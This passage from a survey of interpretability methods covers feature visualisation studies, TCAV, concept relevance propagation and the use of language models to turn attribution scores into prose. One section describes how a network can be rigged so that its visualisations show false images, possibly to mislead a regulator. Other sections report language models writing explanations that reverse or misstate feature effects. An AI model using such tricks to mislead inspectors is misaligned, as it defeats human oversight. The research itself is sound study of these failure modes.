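The first three rows come from Borowski and colleagues, and the last from Zimmermann and colleagues. In the covered-patch task, people shown the mixed or blurred images were also right 66–67% of the time, and the two researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online workers. Simple rules that ignored the reference images did nearly as well. One such rule, always choosing the copy that left the main object visible, was right 63% of the time.

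The result counts against the claim that synthetic images are especially good at revealing causes, but photos didn't help much either. The patches may be part of the problem, since a fixed square often covers several features or only part of the one that matters. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation.

### Larger and newer models

Both studies used GoogLeNet, whose units may be unusually easy to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between a photo that activates a unit strongly and one that activates it weakly, for 767 units in nine networks. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality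 checks.

With photos as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They were right slightly less often for ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, two of the newest designs, than for GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photos in every network for which the researchers made both. The synthetic images came closest to being useful in GoogLeNet, for which most of the settings had originally been tuned, and in a network trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network).

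The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They tested people on slightly less extreme photos instead of those that activated a unit most and least, but kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply with photos as references, and close to chance with synthetic images. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the less extreme photos probably activated the units for the same reasons as the most extreme ones. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, but not to predict its behaviour in general.

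In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this kind of task. They replaced the strongly activating reference photos with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The weakly activating images show what a unit does not respond to, so participants could rule out one of the two photos. Using these scores as baselines reverses a published ranking. ResNet-50 had beaten the transformer by 83% to 80%, but the transformer was 27 points above its baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

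The flaw makes the accuracies in the earlier studies look better than they were. It probably does not explain why photos worked better than synthetic images, because photos also worked better when people saw a single strong reference and no weak ones.

Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others. Participants saw a feature's synthetic image, nine photos that activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in those photos. They either clicked on the place in a new photo where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were trained on labelled photos, and four were "foundation models", large general-purpose models trained in other ways.

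A click score of 50 means that people did no better than clicking a spot of average activation. The larger labelled-photo model scored 86, and the four foundation models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. People also agreed less about how to describe the foundation models' features. They were most confident about DINOv2, a foundation model that came last for both clicks and agreement. So feeling that you understand a feature is a poor guide to whether your description is right.

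A model's classification accuracy did not predict these scores. The best predictor was how concentrated its features were in one part of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for clicks. This fits the idea that a small active region gives people something definite to name. But the correlation is based on six models, and the 2023 study had found no reliable link across single units. Participants also saw synthetic images and photos together, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of them helped.

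### Visualisations that mislead

The experiments with people assume that a synthetic image at least reflects what the unit does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls the network can break this connection. They built a small circuit and added it to GoogLeNet. It combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a detector E that outputs 1 for a natural photo and 0 for a synthetic visualisation. Written as a formula, the new unit computes

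A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large constant. For a photo, E is 1, so the ReLU sets the first part to zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the second part is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photos, but anyone who visualises it gets a doughnut.

The detector can easily tell a visualisation from a photo, because a visualisation starts as noise and never looks much like a photo while it is being generated. It was right 99.5% of the time. The researchers added such circuits to every unit in the last layer and could make a unit's visualisation show another unit's image, or even the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on photos fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

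The researchers also made visualisations misleading without using a detector. They added units to ResNet-50 that stay inactive until the activation exceeds anything a photo produces, which works because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photo does. All 512 units of one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such a trick to hide something from a regulator who relied on visualisations, although the researchers do not know whether this is realistic.

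Most networks contain no such circuit. To study an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared how GoogLeNet processes photos and visualisations of the same class. At each layer, they measured the correlation between their activations and rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between two photos of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photos of different classes. The value was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photo of a cat as a photo of a pizza would be. It rose only in the last third.

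The researchers' conclusion that visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images seems too strong. A synthetic image often repeats one pattern across the picture at an intensity no photo reaches, and this alone could lower the correlation even if the pattern is the right one. The researchers accept that the lowest layers may respond differently to synthetic images and photos, but argue that layers which detect parts of objects should respond similarly to both. Their result is good evidence that a visualisation does not show the route a photo takes through the network to the final layer, but a viewer may still be able to read the correct class from the visualisation. The check covered only last-layer units in one network, with one visualisation method.

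### The impossibility result

Geirhos and colleagues then asked when a visualisation can guarantee correct predictions. For a unit with a single input between 0 and 1, a visualisation might show that the activation has a minimum of 0 at input 0 and a maximum of 1 at input 1. One such unit might stay close to 0 until the input reaches 0.9 and then rise steeply. Another might rise steeply before 0.1 and then increase slowly to 1. Their visualisations are identical, but at an input of 0.5 one activation is close to 0 and the other close to 1. Any prediction for that input will be wrong by nearly half the range for at least one of the units, so always guessing 0.5 without the visualisation has almost the same worst-case error.

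The theorem generalises this. Let f be a unit's activation as a function of the image, with every pixel value and every activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the two images at which f is lowest and highest, along with the activations there, and may use any rule at all to turn them into predictions for other images. For every f there is then another function f′ of the same type, with the same visualisation, for which the rule is wrong on some image by at least

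(f′max − f′min) / 2

This holds when the viewer knows that f is a neural network, even one trained in the standard way, and when they know that f consists of linear pieces or never decreases as its inputs grow. A second theorem shows that for these types of function the viewer cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The few exceptions are constant functions, linear functions of a single input, and, for the second theorem only, functions that the viewer knows to change slowly enough.

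The theorem only rules out a guarantee. The function f′ that the viewer gets wrong must exist, but it need not resemble any unit that training is likely to produce. The viewer's error may also be limited to one image among all possible images, nearly all of which are noise that no camera would record. The theorem is therefore compatible with the 82% accuracy in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. It also applies only to viewers who have nothing except the two extremes. It does not cover viewers who also look at images with intermediate activations, read the weights, or study a network designed to have a simpler structure.

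Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. Their theorem is also a reason for caution about exemplars, because the photos that activate a neuron most strongly reveal just as little about how it responds to other inputs.

### Exemplars depend on the dataset

Another weakness of exemplars is that they can only come from the dataset searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows this with neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, many of the sentences that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of a song, which suggests an obvious description. But the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and reported historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people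 taking things out of bags and pockets.

To see how common this was, the researchers collected the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, plus 29 random sets of sentences, from four datasets. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found one for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Random directions produce patterns about as often as neurons do, so a clear pattern in a gallery is weak evidence that the neuron represents that pattern.

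This is partly because BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and sentences from different datasets in mostly separate regions. The sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other. In another dataset, the furthest sentences are in a different region and resemble each other in a different way. Annotators' mistakes also contributed.

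Some of the disagreement may come from comparing strong responses with weaker ones. The top-ten activations from two datasets covered overlapping ranges in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so one of the patterns described the neuron's weaker responses. Someone with only one dataset could not tell whether its pattern was the weaker one. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise checking every description on several datasets, which matters even more when a language model writes descriptions automatically from these top examples.

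The cutoff for a gallery matters too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that when strong activations are rare, most images above a threshold are only just above it, so moving the threshold slightly can replace many of them. They propose generating images with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

where p(x) is how likely the image is among natural images and β sets how much the activation counts. Every image stays possible, but those that excite the feature more become more likely. The researchers prove that, of all the ways to reach a given average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. They put it into practice for DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, by steering an image generator with the feature's activation. In a two-dimensional toy problem, a small change in the target altered the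 resulting distribution about half as much as it did with a threshold. The method avoids the limits of a fixed dataset, but it depends on an image generator and so has the drawback of learned priors.

### The case for synthetic images

The experiments favoured photos, because the reference photos and the photos that people had to judge both came from ImageNet, a standard collection. Participants could therefore never be misled by a pattern peculiar to that collection. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but natural images vary more than one dataset does, and the results from BERT suggest that a description can fail when the dataset changes. None of these experiments tested people on photos from a different collection, where synthetic images would have the best chance of outperforming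 reference photos.

Synthetic images can also show things that a fixed gallery cannot, such as what would have to change in an image for a second neuron to respond as well. *Feature Visualization* never proposed using them alone. It checked the fur-texture description against photos, for example. It also used synthetic images to show that some neurons, such as one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, have no single subject. Still, in the covered-patch experiment, people who saw both kinds of image did no better than people who saw only one kind.

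Better methods of making synthetic images may change the comparison. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the synthetic image until channels in several layers respond to it with a similar distribution of strengths as they do to a set of reference photos, rather than maximising the activation. This discourages endless repetition of one pattern, which is rare in photos. For units inside the network, the method also weights each response by its relevance to the unit, calculated with LRP. Without this weighting, the image for a neuron that detects beaks might include grass, because birds often stand on it.

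ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the images made with VITAL to the intended class, compared with 21% of those made with the standard method. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, identified the right class for 67% of VITAL's images, 7% of the standard ones and 69% of real photos. In a study, 58 people wrote their own labels for the images, and the labels for VITAL's images were much closer to the correct class names than those for other methods.

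That test is one of the few in which people had to name what they saw, but it used whole classes, which already have names. For units inside the network, participants only rated how closely the synthetic image resembled photos that excited the unit, and VITAL uses such photos as its reference. This makes its images less independent of a dataset, although that independence was the original reason for making synthetic images. If every reference photo for a beak neuron shows a seagull, the synthetic image will probably look like a seagull's beak, and people will probably describe the neuron as responding to seagull beaks.

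## Translating heatmaps into sentences

A heatmap shows an attribution method's numerical scores as colours, so the most direct way to put it into words is to have a program or a language model describe the scores themselves. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) defined this task and compared two ways of doing it for text classifiers. Text is easier than images because each score belongs to a word, which already means something to a reader.

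### What the sentences have to be faithful to

Let W be the text and m the classifier. An attribution method e gives every word a score, and a writing step v turns the words and scores into sentences:

S = e(W, m)

sentences = v(W, S)

The sentences are based on the scores rather than directly on the classifier, so they can be wrong because the scores misrepresent the classifier or because the sentences misrepresent the scores. Feldhus and colleagues deal only with the second kind of error, and use the term explainer-faithfulness for how accurately a sentence describes the scores. A sentence fails if it cites a word that isn't in the text, or claims that a word supported the predicted label when its score counted against it. A sentence that passes may still be wrong about the classifier if the scores are wrong.

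Sentences about every score would be unreadable, so the writing step has to select. Coverage measures how much of the total attribution the selected words account for:

coverage = (sum of |score| over the words mentioned) / (sum of |score| over all words)

The researchers give a fragment of a film review with its scores: "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)". Positive scores count towards the predicted label and negative scores count against it. The absolute values add up to 0.75 + 0.14 + 0.31 + 0.15 = 1.35.

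| Words mentioned | Coverage |
|---|---|
| definitely | 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.56 |
| definitely, movie | 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67 |
| definitely, girl | 1.06 / 1.35 = 0.79 |
| all four | 1.35 / 1.35 = 1.00 |

Coverage does not measure whether a sentence correctly describes the effect of the words it mentions. For example, "The classifier chose this label because of 'definitely' and 'girl'" has a coverage of 0.79, even though "girl" counted against the label. In their experiments, the researchers counted only positive scores. These add up to 1.04 here, so "definitely" alone would have a coverage of 0.72.

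### A template and a prompt

The template method finds high-scoring words and short phrases by sliding a small window along the text, trying different combinations of the words inside it, and keeping those whose average score exceeds a threshold based on the highest scores in that text. It then joins neighbouring words into phrases, keeps the phrases with the most coverage, and inserts them into ready-made sentences such as "The words … and … are most important." The method cannot cite a word that isn't in the text or reverse a score, and it processed 25,000 film reviews in less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. But the sentences are repetitive, and they don't explain why a word might matter.

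For the other method, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the predicted label and the text, with a rounded score in brackets after each word. They told it that the scores came from a later analysis and were not available to the classifier, and asked it to explain the prediction briefly using the scores. When they had earlier put the words and scores in separate lists, GPT-3.5 more often matched words with the wrong scores.

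### Ten readers

To compare the methods, Feldhus and colleagues used predictions by BERT and scores from integrated gradients. They chose 80 film reviews, which BERT had labelled positive or negative, and 120 news articles, which it had sorted into four topics. BERT was wrong about a quarter of the reviews and nearly half of the articles. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read the texts with one kind of explanation at a time and guessed BERT's label. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how helpful and how easy to understand it was. The researchers removed the label and its close synonyms from GPT-3.5's explanations so that they would not give away the answer.

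| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, film reviews | 90.75% | 87.5% | 94.06% |
| Correct guesses, reviews BERT got wrong | 74.49% | 63.90% | 84.65% |
| Correct guesses, news articles | 79.83% | 79.50% | 77.60% |
| Correct guesses, articles BERT got wrong | 70.17% | 69.37% | 64.53% |
| Ease of understanding, film reviews | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| Ease of understanding, news articles | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

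All three kinds of explanation probably helped. Someone who ignored them and always gave the true label would have been right for 75% of the reviews and 53% of the articles. Participants found GPT-3.5's explanations the easiest to understand for both kinds of text, but guessed more accurately with them only for the reviews.

A little over three quarters of that advantage came from the reviews that BERT had misclassified, which made up only a quarter of the set. Accuracy on the others works out at 95 to 97% with every kind of explanation. GPT-3.5 had read the reviews itself, and it remarked that the prediction looked doubtful for 55% of those that BERT had misclassified. With only two possible labels, participants could work out BERT's answer from this remark. GPT-3.5 made such remarks about only 23% of the misclassified articles, where a doubtful prediction still left three possible topics.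 So some of the participants' success probably came from GPT-3.5's own understanding of the reviews, and that part of it is not evidence that GPT-3.5 described the scores accurately.

GPT-3.5 often made mistakes when translating heatmaps into sentences. In one explanation, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". In another, it named "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest scores in the article. It also confused negative scores with negative sentiment, and interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of its explanations of reviews.

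The researchers also trained another language model, T5, to reproduce BERT's label from the explanation alone. It was right for 92% of the news articles and 94% of the reviews when the explanations came from templates, but only 69% and 81% when they came from GPT-3.5. They took this as confirmation that GPT-3.5 was less faithful, but the misquoted words are better evidence, because this comparison may be unfair. The GPT-3.5 figures exactly match 83 of 120 articles and 65 of 80 reviews, the sets with many of BERT's mistakes. The unrounded template figures don't match a whole number of texts in either set, so they seem to come from a larger and probably easier collection.

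### Why readers can prefer the less faithful text

Integrated gradients may give high scores to words that mean little to a reader, such as "a" or "the", and an accurate explanation then has to mention them. GPT-3.5 left out more of these words and added things that readers wanted. In 90% of its explanations of news articles, it described how words were associated with the topic, for instance "oil" and "supply" with business. In a questionnaire, participants rated the usefulness of such associations at 4.5 out of 5 and of summaries at 4.75. But the association between "oil" and business is a fact about the world, and the scores do not show that BERT relied on it. Readers recognise the fact as true and may then trust the explanation without checking the scores.

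Good writing can also increase confidence without improving decisions. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to explain forecasts of a household's electricity use and then to judge the forecasts. The judges correctly estimated the size of a forecast's error 41.7% of the time with the feature scores and performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had a written explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the judges' reported confidence. Judging by a control experiment with placebo text, this increase came from the presence of text rather than its content. The explanations also seemed to make the judges worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal inputs. The judges were language models, so people may react differently.

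### From templates to narratives

Tables are another easy case, because every column has a name, such as "savings" or "age". According to Feldhus and colleagues, designers of explanation systems were already filling in templates in 2004, for a system that explained small-unit military tactics. The only earlier system they found for putting attribution scores into words dates from 2018 and used templates to report scores for credit decisions. Researchers later trained small language models to summarise the scores. With GPT-4, they began to generate "narratives", which also suggest why each feature had its effect, as Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) recount in *How good is my story?*

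Most of these narratives use SHAP, an attribution method that averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.30 with no information about an applicant, 0.50 given only the loan length, 0.20 given only the savings, and 0.50 given both. Loan length adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Savings change the predicted risk by −0.10 if they come first and by 0 if they come second, so their SHAP value is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.20, the difference between the prediction with no information (0.30) and the prediction with both features (0.50).

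A narrative about this applicant can go wrong in three ways. It may give a feature the wrong sign, put the features in the wrong order of importance, or misstate a value such as the length of the loan. To detect these errors, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had a language model extract the signs, rankings and values stated in each narrative, and a program compared them with the original table. The check caught errors in all 60 narratives generated from scrambled tables. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by the researchers, and 7 of those did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording.

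In normal use, the four language models tested got at least 96% of the directions right. The researchers then reversed every direction in the tables, so that scoring five goals, for example, might be listed as lowering a football team's chance of an award. If the models had followed these tables as closely as the real ones, about 4% of the directions in their narratives would have matched the originals. Instead, 15% to 31% matched, depending on the model. The models seem to have replaced directions that made no sense with ones that did. In a student dataset, they did this most often with the number of classes a student had failed. This is a serious weakness, because people need explanations most when a classifier has learned something unexpected.

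High coverage does not rule out such errors. In *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system, the narratives mentioned features that accounted for 94% of the total attribution, but this figure would be the same if they had reversed the direction of every feature's effect. The narratives scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.56 for the raw SHAP values.

### Newer models still misread scores

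He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, asked newer models to describe the four most important features of a prediction. In their first drafts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave the right direction for 98% of the features, but the right rank for only 93% and 90% respectively. (Swapping two features counts as two errors.) The rank accuracy of an older model, DeepSeek-V3, fell from about 90% with four features to 75% with eight.

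He and Martens could correct most of these errors, because a program can compare a narrative with the table. The program listed the features that were wrong, and the language model revised its text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 out of 100 to 3 after two revisions. But when the researchers added a second model to make the text more coherent, 25 to 28 narratives were still unfaithful. The second model's suggestions included discussing all the favourable factors together, which put them in the wrong order of importance, and sometimes reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense.

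In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law-school admission. Each narrative had to explain the three most important features.

| Model | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% |
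| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the direction errors, the model presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the rejection. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the helpful features, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Some models wrote to students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past", the kind of statement that Van den Bulck and colleagues call a plausible falsehood.

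These errors affect some groups more than others. In a dataset of Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women were more likely than men to have experience in that range. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in 37% of narratives about women, compared with 70% for men.

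Newer models still misread scores, though the better ones rarely reverse the direction of a feature's effect. If errors are independent, an accuracy of 98.6% per feature would mean an error in about 4% of narratives with three features. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Even a narrative with no errors would be only as faithful to the model as the SHAP values it describes.

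### Captions for image heatmaps

An image heatmap assigns scores to pixels, so a program that describes it also has to name what the pixels show. Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models*, did this in four steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap and draw a box around each bright region.
2. Cut out each box and have CLIP choose a name for it from a list of everyday objects.
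3. Record the object's position, size and main colours, and which parts of it are brightest.
4. Fill in a template, and give the caption to ChatGPT with a question about the network.

The object's name comes from CLIP, which has no access to the network under study. If the box contains a dog, the caption will include the word "dog" whether the network responded to the ears, the fur or the collar. The caption therefore hides the where/what gap by adding a name that the heatmap does not contain. CLIP also mislabelled some objects. For example, it labelled a go-kart with a driver "car" and gave two identical objects different names, "kite" and "bird".

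ChatGPT did not reliably detect such problems. In one prompt, the caption for the "tiger cat" neuron's heatmap described a dog, and the caption for the "bull mastiff" neuron's heatmap described a cat. ChatGPT repeated both captions, yet concluded that each heatmap was bright on the animal matching its neuron and that the network could probably tell cats from dogs. The researchers judged their system only by looking at examples like these.

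Newer versions give the region to a vision-language model that can describe it more fully. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists its dependence on that model and on the prompt's wording among its limitations. In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead use CLIP to give each of the network's channels a meaning, and combine these meanings using the heatmap's weights. The resulting words depend partly on which channels contributed, which a caption of the cropped region cannot reflect.

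### Sentences modelled on human reasons

Another approach trains a model to write explanations that resemble human-written ones, without using attribution scores. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguish introspective explanations from justifications. An introspective explanation describes how the network reached its output, for instance through the high activation of a certain filter. A justification describes visible evidence that fits the output, such as "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". They chose justifications because these may be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

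Their generator receives the bird classifier's image features and its predicted species, and writes a sentence one word at a time. Training minimises

L − λ · E[p(C | sentence)]

where L is low when the generator predicts the words that people used to describe the photo. The second term rewards sentences from which a separate text classifier can recognise the correct species C, and λ sets the weight of that reward. This favours "red eye", which distinguishes a western grebe from a Laysan albatross, over "white neck", which does not.

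The reward under this objective does not depend on why the bird classifier chose the species. If the classifier had recognised the grebe from the water around it, "red eye" would still receive the full reward. The people who wrote the training sentences were asked only to describe the birds, not to explain a classification.

The sentences can even be wrong about the photo. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (2017) points out that if most birds of a species have a red eye, the generator may mention a red eye that isn't visible. The paper proposes a second model that checks whether the parts named in a sentence appear in the photo. This makes the sentence more accurate about the bird, but does not test whether the classifier used those parts.

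Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected explanations from people. For photos of activities, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because…", with the correct activity filled in. A model trained on these explanations answers a question about an image, writes a justification and highlights the evidence for it. But the annotators explained how they themselves recognised the activity, not how a network did. The researchers also scored the model's justifications by their similarity to human ones, and asked people which they preferred. A network that relied on features people would find strange would therefore score better if its justifications left those features out.

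The highlighted evidence has the same limitation. The model computes one attention map to choose its answer and another to justify it. An earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), acknowledges that the model need not attend to the same evidence both times.

*CAuSE* (2025) tries to tie the text more closely to the network by starting the generator from the classifier's activations. Access to activations is not enough, since the generator built by Hendricks and colleagues also received features from the classifier. Training must also reward the generator for using the activations to describe the classifier's reasons. The same problem arises with language models trained to read activations.

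A more direct test is to change the evidence that an explanation cites. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, prompted vision-language models to answer questions about images and explain their answers. They then split each explanation into visual concepts, edited the image to alter one of them, and checked whether the answer and explanation changed to match. On 120 examples, several models often cited concepts that did not have the effect their explanations implied. If a model's explanation for calling a meal unhealthy is the hot dog, and the answer stays the same when the hot dog is removed, the explanation was probably wrong. However, the second answer might be based on something else in the edited image, such as the chips, so a single edit cannot prove that the original explanation was wrong.

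## Attaching human concepts to heatmaps

Researchers can edit a photo to test whether a network's answer depends on a named concept, but they have to repeat the edit for every photo. They can also look for a representation of the concept in the network's activations and measure how strongly the output depends on it. This links the name to the network's own activations, which a caption from an outside model such as CLIP does not do.

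### Testing for a concept the user supplies

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. Suppose a user wants to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The user defines "striped" by collecting examples, and the method then has four steps:

1. Run photos of striped things and a set of random photos through the network, and record the activations in one layer.
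2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped photos, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each zebra photo, compute S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. This "directional derivative" is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in the striped direction.
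4. Count how often S is positive. The share of zebra photos with a positive S is the TCAV score.

In a layer with only two units, the striped photos might have average activations of (5, 4) and the random photos (1, 1), a difference of (4, 3). If both sets are equally spread out in every direction, v points in the same direction as this difference, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6). For the first zebra photo below, S is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2.

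| Zebra photo | Gradient | S for "striped" (0.8, 0.6) | S for random concept A (0.6, −0.8) | S for random concept B (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | −2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 2.4 | 1.8 | −2.4 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The random concepts come from classifiers that separate one set of random photos from another. Such a classifier always produces a direction, even if it means nothing. Reversing a direction reverses every sign, so random directions score about 0.5 on average. A single one could still reach 0.8 by luck, so Kim and colleagues learn each concept's vector many times, typically 500, with different random photos, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras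 but failed this test.

The concepts that passed were often sensible, such as red for fire engines. Others pointed to biases in the training photos, such as "female", which was highly relevant to the class "apron". The scores also helped to explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. A type of aneurysm typical of moderate cases had a fairly high score for the mild grade.

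Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions on photos of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. When 50 people looked at heatmaps for two of the networks, they correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The heatmaps did this poorly even though the caption was always in the same place, so location should have been enough to judge which mattered more. But the test also favoured TCAV, because the researchers could make perfect examples of both concepts from the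 training material.

### What a concept direction can miss

With ordinary concepts, the score depends on which random photos the user collects. In the toy example, another set might give the vector (0.6, 0.8), which is only 16 degrees away. S for the second photo would change from 0.2 to −0.2, and the TCAV score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of S shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random photos. The TCAV score may stay unstable even with many random photos, because S can come out positive or negative for photos where it would otherwise be zero.

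In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) attribute the score's instability to the yes-or-no count and replace it with a smooth function, so a small change in S changes the score only slightly. With one setting, a single vector gives the same expected score as averaging over many vectors, with no more variance. The score is more stable, but the vector may still represent something other than the intended concept.

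One reason to suspect this is that vectors for the same concept can give conflicting results in different layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found a case where the concept "cross" seemed to count in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next. The paper speculates that the vectors in different layers represent different components of the concept.

The vector may also track something that often accompanies the concept. If most of the striped photos show animals on grass, v will point partly towards grass, and a network that recognises zebras by the grass will get a high score for stripes. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a general problem, in which a concept's score absorbs the contributions of correlated concepts. As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the random photos with photos of related concepts, such as dots and meshes. If those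 photos also show animals on grass, the classifier cannot use grass to separate the two sets. However, this removes only the correlations that the user has thought of.

Users can add a concept at any time without retraining the network, and Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 photos to do so. But TCAV also tests only the concepts that users choose, so if a network recognises zebras by a kind of tree that nobody thinks of testing, TCAV will not reveal it.

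### A separate heatmap for each channel

Achtibat and colleagues avoid the need to guess by starting from the network's own channels. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), also says where in a photo a channel mattered, which TCAV does not. It changes one step of LRP, in which each unit j passes part of its share of the output score, called its relevance Rⱼ, back to each unit i that feeds it:

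Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i supplied to unit j, and zⱼ is the total that j received. CRP uses the same rule, but at one layer it sets relevance to zero for every channel except the chosen one. The relevance that reaches the pixels then forms a heatmap for that channel alone.

In the earlier example, Grad-CAM added the contributions of an ear channel (2 on the left of the photo, 0 on the right) to those of a fur channel (3 and 1). If LRP assigns the same numbers as relevances, CRP gives separate heatmaps for ears (total 2) and fur (total 4), so users can see where each channel mattered and that fur mattered more. They can also restrict the pass to a group of channels.

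To find out what a channel detects, the researchers look at reference images in which it was most *relevant* to a prediction, rather than most active, and mask the parts that its heatmap leaves dark. In a VGG-16 classifier, the images that most activated several channels suggested that the channels detected white strokes, but the images in which they were most relevant showed written characters, including faint watermarks on photos of safes, whistles and can openers. One of these channels also helped the network recognise the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs, so deleting the channel to stop the network relying on watermarks could have impaired its recognition of these features.

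Relevance can also distinguish channels that look alike. Four channels were active on buttons and keys, but for a photo of a remote control, those that detected round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", while one that detected keyboard keys counted against it.

CRP produces heatmaps and images, but a person still has to supply the words. Achtibat and colleagues based the names in the bird example, such as "red spot" and "black eyes", on what they call their "subjective understanding" of the reference images. Masking removes some of the distracting background, but the names are still guesses from those images.

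The researchers tested whether people could use these explanations. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. For each explanation method, 25 online workers judged whether the border had affected a prediction.

| Explanation | Recognised the border's effect | Correctly ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
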